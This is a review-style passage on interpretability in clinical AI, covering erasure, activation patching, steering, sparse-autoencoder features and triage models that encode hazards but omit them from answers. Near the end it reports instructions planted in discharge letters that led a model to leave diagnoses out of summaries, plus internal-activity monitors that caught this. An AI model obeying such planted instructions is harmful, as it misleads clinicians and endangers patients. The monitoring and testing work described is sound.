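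After this step, patients with and without the property have the same average representation, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess. No other linear eraser achieves this with a smaller average squared change. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee holds only for linear probes and only on the data used to fit the eraser. A linear probe that scores 0.5 on that data shows that the eraser was computed correctly, but is no evidence about new patients.

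Erasure is harder to interpret when the property is correlated with the disease. Suppose one entry of the representation is 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for everyone else, and carries no other information about chest drains. Half of the patients have a drain. Of these, 80% have a pneumothorax, compared with 20% of the patients without a drain, so the entry averages 0.8 with a drain and 0.2 without. An eraser given the drain labels can make the averages equal by subtracting 0.3 from patients with drains and adding 0.3 to the others. *LEACE* derives a version of its eraser that uses the labels in this way.

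| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1 becomes 0.7 | 1 becomes 1.3 |
| No pneumothorax | 0 becomes −0.3 | 0 becomes 0.3 |

The erasure has made both averages 0.5, but it has also shrunk the gap between a pneumothorax patient with a drain and a healthy patient without one from 1 to 0.4. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the entry now depends on whether they have a drain, which it didn't before.

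He and colleagues proved that whenever a property is associated with the diagnosis, an eraser can't equalise the averages both overall and within each diagnosis without destroying the disease's linear signal. They confirmed the problem on hospital chest X-rays with three image models. After LEACE, drains remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A version that equalised averages within each diagnosis recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE.

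A loss of accuracy after erasing "drain" doesn't prove that the model was using drains, because the erasure may also have removed some of the disease signal. The usual control is to erase the same number of random directions, but these rarely overlap with the disease signal, so the auditor should also try erasing drains within each diagnosis. If erasure has no effect and a newly fitted probe can't recover the property, the model probably doesn't use the linear part of that information at that layer, though it may still use a nonlinear part.

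### Patching one case into another

Activation patching uses numbers that the model itself computed for another case. The auditor runs a source case and a target case through the model, then runs the target again while replacing its representation at position i of one layer:

h(target, i) ← h(source, i)

A patch's effect is measured by how far it moves the target's output towards the source's. An unrelated patch may also move the output, so the choice of control matters. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which patches demographic identities in a language model, includes several controls. One patches a case with its own numbers, which should change nothing. Another uses patches from randomly chosen other identities to show whether the effect is specific to the intended one. A third shuffles the patch's entries, which preserves its size but removes its structure.

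Huang and Chang applied patching to their counting network, a transformer trained on images of black squares and rectangles. They paired an image of two objects with a copy that had one object removed. Copying the remaining object's middle-layer representation from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the object looks identical in both. The reverse swap changed the answer from 2 to 1.

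They also trained linear probes to predict the count from the object patches and from the summary token, the list of numbers from which the network computes its answer.

| Position | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object patches: probe | low accuracy | weak, but rising | above 90% |
| Object patches: patching | changes the answer | changes the answer | no effect |
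| Summary token: probe | low accuracy | above 90% | above 90% |
| Summary token: patching | no effect | no effect | changes the answer |

The count can be decoded from the object patches in the final layers, but these patches don't influence the answer, the reverse of the mismatch in the middle layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention moves information from the object patches to the summary token in the middle layers, and that this transfer is over by the final layers. The summary token already contains a good estimate of the count in the middle layers, but later layers are still adding to it, which could explain why replacing the token in the middle layers has no effect.

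The same pattern held in 20 pairs of images, all synthetic. The information that influenced the answer was also imprecise. In one pair, where one image had four objects and the other had one, patching the shared object raised the answer only from 1 to 2. Each probe used a single object patch, so a probe on several patches together might have found more information in the middle layers.

A null result from patching applies only to the position and layer that were patched, because the network may already have copied the information elsewhere, or later layers may overwrite the patch.

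### Gender and race in clinical language models

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used patching to locate information about patients' gender and race in OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open language model. They asked the model to describe a typical patient with a given disease. For multiple sclerosis, it described a woman 94% of the time, although about 76% of US patients are women.

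The group took the numbers that the model computes for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and patched them into the last token of the disease's name, at every layer in turn. They measured the effect as

(p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the word "Male" before the patch and p* the probability after it. A score of 1 means that the patch made "Male" certain. The effect was concentrated in layer 18. At normal strength the patch did not reverse the patient's gender, but at double strength every description became male and the text stayed fluent. Numbers from the word "prostate", in a request about prostate cancer, had the same effect. They also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, teachers and other workers.

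Information about race was more spread out than information about gender. Patches in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20 affected race, but patching a single layer changed it less reliably than it changed gender. Patching several neighbouring layers at once worked better. In the published version of the study, Ahsan and colleagues report finding concentrated gender information in three open models.

They then tested whether these attributes affect a clinical judgement. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced the gendered words with "patient", and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with a "Female" patch than with a "Male" one, and 8.25 points more often with a "Black" patch than with a "White" one. The 8.25-point difference varied considerably with the wording of the question. Stating the attribute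 in the question gave differences of 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 points for race.

Every summary in this comparison received a patch, so a general disturbance from patching is unlikely to explain the differences. The model uses gender and race here. But the patches were applied at double strength, so the effect in ordinary notes could be smaller. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so deciding whether the gender difference is an error requires clinical judgment.

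### Steering

Steering adds a chosen direction to the representation:

h′ = h + αv

The direction v is often the difference between the average representations of two groups of cases, or the weights of a probe. The number α sets the strength. The auditor measures how the output changes as α increases, and compares this with the change from random directions of the same length. A change specific to v shows that v can move the output, but not that the model normally relies on it, since a large α can produce representations that no real case would. A null result covers only the directions, layers and strengths the auditor tried. It is more convincing if the same code can steer some other behaviour. A later section covers steering experiments on clinical triage models.

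Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's mistakes on medical exam questions. The model answered each training question ten times. Liu calls a long wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got the question right in at least 60% of its attempts. Such mistakes look easy to correct, because the model usually gets the question right.

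A probe on the last token of the written answer distinguished overthinking from other mistakes with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing "other" would score 66.7%. The probe correctly identified 34% of the overthinking cases and 90% of the other mistakes, so its balanced accuracy (the average of the two) was 62.3%, where chance is 50%. The paper's abstract gives 71.6% as the balanced accuracy, which makes the signal look stronger than it is.

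Liu then tested 29 steering configurations, mostly on the full set of 1,273 test questions, and none reliably raised accuracy. Steering along directions specific to each type of mistake changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% CI −2.8 to 2.4), and steering along a direction common to all types lowered it by 12.1 points. Steering did change 38% to 56% of the answers in the conditions Liu examined in detail, and the same code successfully steered refusals. Each comparison had only about a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, so the conclusion rests on all the configurations together, and these are not independent because they share test questions.

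Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, with 177 answers becoming wrong and 131 becoming right. Erasing ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The overthinking direction therefore seems to overlap with something the model needs in order to answer correctly. This control is fairly weak, because ten directions are few and a random direction probably removes less of the representation than a difference between group averages does. Liu used the simple projection, not full LEACE. A variant that rescaled the direction first lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not significant.

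Steering may have failed partly because of timing. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached only 54.4%. Most of the signal appears while the model is writing, so a probe that detects it may be picking up traces of a mistake that has already happened. Such traces can still be useful. Liu trained another probe to predict whether an answer was correct. Withholding the 40% of answers it rated least likely to be correct raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%.

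The null result also does not hold for every kind of edit. Liu trained a small nonlinear network to adjust the representation, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct answers incorrect.

Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, did find a gain from steering on the same test questions, using another model of similar size. Strengthening internal features that are active around words typical of reasoning raised accuracy from 56.8% to 59.7%. They left the comparison with random features to future work, so it is unclear whether these particular features were responsible. The model also wrote longer answers, although answer length did not correlate with accuracy within each condition.

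### Features from sparse autoencoders

The features in that experiment came from a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder computes the feature values z from a representation h, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)

where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction and Ω(z) penalises having many active features. Some versions simply keep a fixed number of the largest values, such as 64 out of 8,192. Each feature j has its own direction d_j, and an auditor can ablate a set S of features by subtracting their contributions:

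h′ = h − Σ z_j d_j (summed over the features in S)

Anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in h′. The control is to remove the same number of random features, preferably ones about as active as the features being tested.

The features have no names, so researchers interpret them from the text that activates them most. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for features that predict a patient's race from hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which state the patient's race. In two Gemma-2 models, the most predictive feature activated on "African American" but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

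They then raised this feature while asking whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race. The experiment shows a harmful association but does not isolate race, because raising the feature may also strengthen whatever the model associates with gunshot wounds and prison.

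Ahsan and Wallace had the smaller model invent patients with cocaine abuse. Removing the feature lowered the proportion who were Black from 88% to 46%, while telling the model to avoid stereotypes lowered it to 64%. On more realistic tasks with patients' notes, removing the feature did not reliably reduce bias.

Researchers can select features by their effects, without relying on the features' labels. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) did this in three models that write chest X-ray reports. They picked about 500 candidate features per layer, ablated each one on 100 validation X-rays, and counted clinical errors with an automatic scoring model. For later reports, they removed the features whose ablation had reduced errors and doubled those whose ablation had increased them. On separate test X-rays, a combined quality score improved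 by 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0% in the three models. Liu had chosen directions mostly because they separated groups of answers, which may partly explain the different outcome.

### Suppressing artefacts in clinical notes

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used sparse autoencoders to remove possible shortcuts from models that use intensive-care patients' discharge notes to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. These notes contain line breaks, list markers, section headings, and placeholders where de-identification software has removed names and dates. These marks may correlate with the outcome even though they are not signs of illness, for instance because staff write more about some patients than others.

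Mu and Chen trained autoencoders on two clinical language models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer. A general language model then labelled each feature using the ten passages that activated it most. They ran the labelling three times and chose a feature for removal only if every run classed it as a formatting or de-identification artefact unrelated to mortality. They subtracted the chosen features at one layer and trained the later layers on the result. This differs from ablating a finished model because the later layers can learn to compensate.

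The table gives the AUROC for one type of autoencoder. For comparison, Mu and Chen also deleted the visible artefacts from the notes before ordinary training.

| Model and layer | Ordinary training | Artefacts deleted from the text | Artefact features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |
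| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |

Suppression improved slightly on ordinary training in three of the four settings. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, deleting the artefacts from the text did almost as well and needed no access to the model's internals. Mu and Chen also report gains in F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, but these gains depended on a fixed threshold of 0.5. When Mu and Chen chose the threshold on validation data, none of the eight configurations in their main comparison was significantly better than ordinary training.

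In a check on specificity, blocking artefact features in ClinicalBERT improved predictions, while blocking an equal number of mortality-related features made them worse. The labels therefore capture a real difference, although blocking a random set of features would have been a useful third comparison.

Mu and Chen also estimated how much each feature contributed to the trained model's predictions. On 30 notes, the estimates ranked features in almost the same order as removing them one at a time did (a correlation of 0.976). Features for palliative care and acute kidney failure raised the predicted risk, and features for walking independently lowered it. A feature for mentions of discharge also lowered the predicted risk, which might reflect the patient's recovery or only the way staff write notes.

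No clinicians checked the labels. Mu and Chen also tested the models on an older collection of notes, but it came from the same hospital, so the study does not show whether suppressing these artefacts helps a model at a hospital with different templates.

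## Triage models that register an emergency and do not report it

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. If a language model advises someone with an emergency to book a routine appointment, its representations may lack the signs of the emergency, or they may contain signs that the answer doesn't reflect. In *Interpretability without actionability*, published in March 2026, Sanjay Basu and colleagues tried four ways to correct a model that already contains the information. They concluded that the language model Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct encodes clinical hazards almost perfectly, reports fewer than half of them, and can be corrected in only a minority of cases.

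### The cases and the probe

The study used 400 vignettes, or short case descriptions. A physician wrote 200 of them, of which 132 describe a hazard and 68 are benign. The other 200 are real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, of which 12 describe a hazard. Three physicians labelled each case independently and settled disagreements by consensus. The 144 hazards range from anaphylaxis and obstetric emergencies to missed prescriptions and breaches of privacy.

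The prompt told the model that a care coordinator had shared a patient's message, and asked whether the message contained a hazard and what to do about it. The model answered in free text, and a program (the parser) searched the answer for phrases such as "call 911", "emergency room" and "call your doctor", counting a hazard as detected if it found any of them. On this measure Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases. A second model, Steerling-8B, detected 51 hazards and flagged 78 benign cases.

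To build the probe, Basu and colleagues averaged Qwen's representations over all input tokens and fitted a regularised logistic regression at each of the model's 28 layers. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the cases and testing on the remaining fifth, until every case had been tested. The best layer, layer 23, reached an AUROC of 0.982 (95% CI 0.968 to 0.993). The study subtracts the model's sensitivity of 0.451 from this to get 0.531, which it presents as a 53-point gap between the information the model encodes and its output.

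### What remains of the 53-point gap

Subtracting sensitivity from AUROC mixes two different measures, because only sensitivity depends on the threshold. A model that ranked every hazard above every benign case would have an AUROC of 1.0, but with too high a threshold its sensitivity could be 0.45. The subtraction would then show a gap of 55 points, although lowering the threshold would close it.

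It is fairer to compare the probe with Qwen's answers at the same false-alarm rate. The answers flagged 15.6% of the benign cases. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. If the probe's sensitivity at 15.6% is s, that area is at most 0.156 × s + 0.844, even if the probe detects every hazard at all higher rates. The probe's AUROC is 0.982, so s must be at least 0.88. At Qwen's false-alarm rate, the probe would therefore detect at least 88% of the hazards, compared with the 45% that the answers detected.

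The gap shrinks considerably when the answers are parsed more carefully. Because the prompt came from a care coordinator, Qwen often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the parser missed because it was matching "call your doctor". With a refined parser, sensitivity rose to 0.729, or 105 of the 144 hazards, so about half of the 79 supposed misses were parsing errors. Basu and colleagues put the remaining gap at 25 points by repeating the original subtraction. If the refined parser flags at least as many benign cases as the first one did, a like-for-like gap lies between 15 and 27 points. Some of the remaining misses may also be correct answers, because the hazards include 21 privacy problems, and a good reply to one of those might never mention a doctor or a hospital.

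The make-up of the dataset is a bigger problem for the probe. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases are real messages. A classifier that knew only where a case came from, and called every physician-written case a hazard, would have a sensitivity of 132/144 and a specificity of 188/256. For a yes-or-no classifier, AUROC is the average of the two:

(132/144 + 188/256) / 2 = (0.917 + 0.734) / 2 ≈ 0.83

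The study does not report this baseline, which is calculated here from its case counts. The same rule would classify 80% of the cases correctly, compared with 70% for Qwen's answers under the first parser. Real messages probably differ from a physician's vignettes in length, spelling and tone, so a probe could score well by detecting those differences.

The study doesn't report how well the probe performs within a single source, and its appendix gives only pooled figures for each layer. Still, the counts limit how much of the probe's performance the source can explain. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 ways to pair a hazard with a benign case. If the published AUROC of 0.982 ranks all 400 cases together, the probe ranks about 680 of these pairs wrongly. In 8,976 of the pairs, both cases come from the physician's vignettes. Even if all the errors fell among those pairs, the AUROC within the vignettes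 would still be about 0.92. For the real messages, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of only about 0.70, and 12 hazards would be too few for a precise estimate.

The probe therefore did more than recognise the source, at least among the physician's vignettes. On those vignettes, Qwen's answers hardly separated hazards from benign cases. The first parser found a warning in 47% of its answers to hazards and 32% of its answers to benign cases, an AUROC of 0.57.

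Vocabulary could explain much of what the probe detected. The AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, where the model has done little or no processing, and it stayed above 0.95 at every layer. An average of early representations is little more than a summary of the words in a message. A physician writing a message to illustrate a paediatric overdose or a drug interaction will tend to use words that rarely appear in a benign case. The study has no word-count baseline. In Tayebi Arasteh's work on evidence strength, such a baseline outperformed the probes on every model.

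As in the evidence-strength study, the probe also had an advantage, because it learned from about 320 labelled cases in each round while Qwen had only a few sentences of instructions. The result shows that Qwen's representations preserve information that separates hazards from benign cases, even when one person wrote both, but not that Qwen had in any sense judged the hazards to be dangerous. Qwen's answers still failed in some cases, since even the refined parser found no recommendation of urgent action for 39 hazards, 27% of the total.

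### Four attempts at correction

Basu and colleagues then tested methods for turning missed hazards into detected ones and counted how many correct detections each method lost. They used the first parser throughout.

| Method | Missed hazards recovered | Correct detections lost | Random control: recovered, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard concepts to zero (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
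| Raising sparse-autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Adding a direction at layer 22, strength 1 (Qwen) | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | not reported |
| The same, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | not reported |
| Adding a direction at layer 23, strength 1 (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
| The same, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

Steerling-8B is a concept bottleneck model. It computes a value between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 named medical concepts, and users can overwrite these values, which feed into its answer. The researchers picked the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard and tested the method on the physician's vignettes. Their best result came from setting those concepts to zero, which ought to make hazards harder to detect if the concepts did what their names suggest. Setting random concepts to zero recovered more hazards and lost slightly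 more detections, but the difference between the targeted and random changes was not significant (p = 0.84). Because 99.92% of all concept values were already below 0.01, setting them to zero left little to change. The study also didn't fit hazard probes to Steerling, so this experiment can't show whether a model's decodable knowledge of hazards can be put to use.

For Qwen, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the top 20 to their average value in detected hazards, and then to twice that value. No detection changed in either direction. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. The edit may also have been too small, because they changed only 20 features and about 1,455 were active on a typical token. Or the code may have had no effect at all, and the study reports no check like Liu's test on refusals.

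The group first used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to rank possible next words. At the last token of the prompt, words such as "911" and "ambulance" never ranked near the top, even for hazards that Qwen went on to detect. This isn't very informative, because that token determines the first word of the reply, and few replies begin with "911". The lens did show that detected and missed hazards differed most at layer 22, so the group took the average difference between their representations there and added it at the last token. The study calls this activation patching, but it is steering in this reference's terminology.

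**A direction at layer 23.** The last method did the same at layer 23, where the probe worked best, and gave the best result of the four. At strength 10 it recovered 24% of the missed hazards and lost 6% of the correct detections, a net gain of 15 cases. A random direction did as well as the chosen one at strength 1, but at strength 5 the random direction had a net loss of 6 cases and the chosen one had a net gain of 10. The group ran out of computing time for the random-direction control at strength 10.

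That gain of 15 is hard to interpret. The study doesn't report what steering did to the 256 benign cases, and a direction that made Qwen recommend urgent care for everyone would also recover hazards. The group also computed the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so there is no evidence that it works on new patients.

The parser may have affected the direction as well. Basu and colleagues argue that its errors apply equally with and without steering and so don't bias the comparison. But in about half of the "missed" hazards used to compute the direction, Qwen had recommended action in words the parser didn't recognize. The direction may partly encode the difference between "call your doctor" and "contact the patient's provider", in which case some of the recovered hazards reflect only a change in phrasing. Repeating the experiment with the refined parser and counting new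 false alarms would settle this.

### Does the answer format cause the misses?

Basu's probe averaged over the whole message, but a model begins its answer from the last token of the prompt. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, David Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined what happens between the message and that last token. They used 60 cases and asked for the answer either as a single letter from A to D or in free text. The four options were to monitor the problem at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. In half the cases, two neighbouring options counted as correct.

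Two language models scored the free-text answers, and their verdicts matched a clinician's in 14 of 16 sampled cases. The table shows accuracy when the patient described the problem in conversational language.

| Model | Multiple choice | Free text | Difference (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | +16.7 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | −10.0 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% | −6.7 | 0.45 |

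One format made the smallest model look worse and the other two look better, though the difference for Qwen could easily be chance. With more formal case descriptions, the differences went in the same directions, but none was significant.

Most of the changed answers moved by one level of urgency. In 14 cases, Gemma 3 4B was correct only in free text. In 13 of these, its multiple-choice answer was "in the next few weeks" when the patient needed to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The group then tested all 23 other orders of the options. Gemma 3 4B showed no bias toward a particular letter, and its average accuracy rose to 69.8%, close to its free-text score. Its poor result therefore came largely from how the original order interacted with its tendency to choose certain recommendations. The other two models still scored 5 to 7 points higher on multiple choice than on free text after shuffling.

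Fraile Navarro and colleagues test two explanations of the format effect. The representation-shift hypothesis is that adding the answer options changes how the model represents the case. The output-mapping hypothesis is that the representation stays much the same and the format changes how the model turns it into an answer. The distinction matters to an auditor because, under output mapping, a model could represent the patient soundly and still score poorly on multiple-choice questions.

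They fitted probes to sparse-autoencoder features to predict whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. Over the tokens of the case description, the AUROC was between 0.95 and 1.00 in all three models and differed by at most 0.009 between formats. The design guarantees this similarity between formats, so it is not good evidence for output mapping. The answer options come after the case description, and in these models later tokens cannot affect the representations of earlier ones. The description's representation is therefore the same under both formats, except for rounding and a small difference in how Qwen splits the last few characters. They acknowledge this in their limitations and check it in an appendix. To test the representation-shift hypothesis, they would have to put the options before the case and probe for urgency again. In one experiment they moved the formatting instructions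 to the front, but they used it only to predict which of Gemma 3 4B's answers would change between formats.

At the last token of the prompt, the probe scores were lower.

| Model | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The drop can't explain the format effect by itself, because it is about as large for free text as for multiple choice. Qwen's score also can't mean that information about urgency never reaches its answer, because Qwen chose an acceptable letter in 75% of all cases and in 75% of those where emergency care was acceptable. The group probed layer 31 of 36, so the remaining layers could bring in information from the case description. The sparse autoencoder also failed to reconstruct about 34% of Qwen's representation at that layer, and the missing part may contain the signal.

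The group also selected three features in each model that respond to medical text. These features almost always peaked within the case description, and they were inactive in all 60 cases at the token where the model chooses a letter. In the two Gemma models, features that peak on the answer options and instructions accounted for 92% to 93% of the direct effect on the scores for the four letters, though that calculation leaves out the later layers. The medical features distinguish medical text from ordinary text, not urgent cases from mild ones, so their inactivity is weak evidence about whether urgency influenced the choice.

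All this evidence is correlational. The group also intervened on Gemma 3 4B by ablating the three features most closely tied to the format or by steering against the difference between formats, but at most 2 of 60 answers changed. The ablation removed only about 0.4% of the representation on an average token, so a null result was likely whichever hypothesis is correct. The group plans to patch the last token's representation from one format into the other. If that made the multiple-choice answer match the free-text one, it would show that the difference passes through that token.

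One result in the study is a closer example than Basu's gap of a model that encodes an emergency but doesn't report it. Gemma 3 4B recommended the emergency department in only 2 of the 1,380 shuffled prompts, although that was an acceptable answer for 28 of the 60 cases and the probe could identify those cases even at the last token. The harm is less clear, because in 24 of the 28 cases it was also acceptable to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The other four required emergency care, and the model got all four wrong in every format the study breaks down.

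### Larger models and the choice of threshold

These models are small by the standards of late 2026. The closest later studies of larger models don't repeat Basu's design, but they are relevant to interpreting its results.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reanalysed a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, had sent only about 48% of emergency cases to hospital, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. They asked four models, including GPT-5-mini (the model reported to be behind the service) and Claude Fable 5, for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate request, for a recommendation. The stated probabilities separated emergencies from other cases with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. Adding cases in which physicians were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department lowered the range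 to 0.88 to 0.94.

Subtracting a sensitivity of 48% from those AUROCs would give a gap of about 50 points, nearly the same as Basu's, without any examination of a model's internals. Much of this gap comes from the threshold. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency is five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by about half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The threshold doesn't explain the whole gap, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate. Yamin and colleagues couldn't reproduce ChatGPT Health exactly because its configuration is not public. The other models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies without being told how to weigh the two errors, at false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

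Basu's group tried a prompt that asked for attention to urgent signs, but only on Steerling-8B, and they did not ask Qwen for a probability. A better prompt might therefore have recovered some of the hazards that steering did not. Small models may respond less well to such prompts, however. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, run with minimal reasoning, barely changed its threshold whatever costs they stated.

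Stronger models can still fail to act on information they have produced. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested cancer treatment decisions and found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the model's written reasoning included the correct next step but its final decision did not follow it. The model may have considered and rejected the step in some of these items, so the figures are best taken as an upper limit on how often this failure occurs.

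*What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B using a second network that translates representations into sentences. The model received 20 plainly unsafe clinical requests. Signs of a safety concern appeared while it processed 11 of the 14 requests it refused and all 6 it complied with. So a concern can be decodable in a larger model without determining the answer, although this was a small test of 20 requests to one model.

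### The probe as a separate alarm

Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model's answers alone and using the probe as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. This avoids the main difficulty with steering. The monitor needs hazards to be decodable, but it doesn't need the model to use that information, and it can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one. It also adds little computation. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes probes that monitor 29 open models as they generate text, and reports a serving overhead of under 0.5%. One version turns on a safeguard when it detects a medical risk.

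An alarm's usefulness depends on how rare hazards are. Suppose a probe detects 90% of hazards with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and its errors are independent of the model's. In 1,000 messages like Basu's real ones, about 60 would contain a hazard. Qwen's answers missed 9 of the 12 real hazards under the first parser, so they would miss about 45 of the 60, and the probe would flag about 40 of those. It would also flag about 85 benign messages that the model had handled correctly. Staff would read 125 messages to find 40 missed hazards, which many clinics might accept. With a false-alarm rate of 30%, they would read almost 300.

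Nobody knows whether Basu's probe would reach 90% on real messages. Differences between message sources may have helped the probe, but in use every message would come from patients. The study has only 12 real hazards on which to measure how well the probe works without those differences. Probes also tend to lose accuracy on new data. Liu's probe for wrong answers to medical exam questions had an AUROC of 0.716 on held-out answers from its training set and 0.610 on the separate test questions. Hauke and colleagues warn that an alarm based on the concern they detected would go off too often on sensitive but harmless clinical material.

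The probe should also be compared with simpler alarms. A text classifier trained on the same labelled messages needs no access to the model's internals, and the high AUROC at layer 0 suggests that it might do nearly as well as the probe. Another option is to ask the model how likely an emergency is. In Liu's experiment, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.635, slightly better than the probe, though asking for it lowered the model's accuracy by 5.7 points. The probe beat the best of five other measures of uncertainty, which had an AUROC of 0.569.

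The case for a probe is stronger when the answer doesn't show the problem and the input can't be trusted. Hauke and colleagues planted instructions in hospital discharge letters that led Gemma-3-27B to leave diagnoses out of its summaries. A monitor given a translation of the model's internal activity flagged 45 to 49 of 50 such summaries, depending on how the instructions were planted. Given only the summary, the same monitor flagged 1 or 2. The result for omitted diagnoses held in Llama-3.3-70B. For another type of manipulation, which made the model recommend a particular drug, the internal monitor caught as few as 7 of 50 cases in Gemma. In Llama, it flagged one version of this manipulation no more often than it flagged unaltered letters.

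## Whether image classifiers use the race, sex and age they encode

The usual concern about patients' race, sex and age is that an image classifier uses them when it should ignore them, whereas the models in the triage studies failed to use information that mattered. This concern grew in 2022, when Gichoya and colleagues showed that neural networks can predict self-reported race from chest X-rays, chest CT scans (AUROC 0.87 and 0.90 on two outside datasets) and mammograms (AUROC 0.81).

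To check whether a physical difference between patients explained the result, the group then trained simple classifiers to predict race from one or more possible confounders, without the image.

| Information given to the classifier | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels (two datasets) | 0.61 and 0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |

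Networks trained on the X-rays themselves predicted race with an AUROC above 0.95. Clipping the brightest pixels, which removes most information about bone density, left the AUROC for Black patients at 0.96 in one dataset. Networks were usually almost as accurate with one ninth of the image as with all of it. They could also predict race from some filtered images that no longer looked like X-rays to the study's radiologists. Cropping or blurring an X-ray is therefore unlikely to remove the information about race.

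Differences in how staff take the images are harder to rule out. Gichoya and colleagues noted that two of their datasets came from hospitals that imaged all patients in the same places and by the same processes, presumably regardless of race. But *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the technical settings used to take the images contribute to AI recognition of race, and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias.

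*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defined underdiagnosis as calling a sick patient healthy and found it more common in women and in young, Black and low-income patients. Gichoya and colleagues later measured no new disparities in diagnosis. They combined the known disparities with their own result and concluded that models appear to use race. But a classifier could encode race and also make more errors in one group without the encoding causing those errors.

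### The frozen-backbone test

Gichoya's group had also recovered race from networks trained only to detect disease. Glocker and colleagues examined what auditors can conclude from this kind of test. The auditor takes a trained disease network, replaces its last layer with one that has an output for each racial group, and freezes the rest, called the backbone. The auditor then trains the new layer on patients' self-reported race and measures its AUROC on held-out patients.

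This test is a linear probe on the second-to-last layer, so a high score doesn't show whether the original last layer used race. The researchers demonstrated the problem by running the test on four backbones. The table gives the AUROC for separating each racial group from the other two in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford.

| Backbone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
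| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The second network can't have learned to associate race with disease, because all its training patients were White. The third had never processed an X-ray. Both gave nearly the same result as the first, so an auditor should expect an AUROC of 0.78 from any reasonable set of image features. The results for sex were similar, with an AUROC above 0.90 for all three trained backbones.

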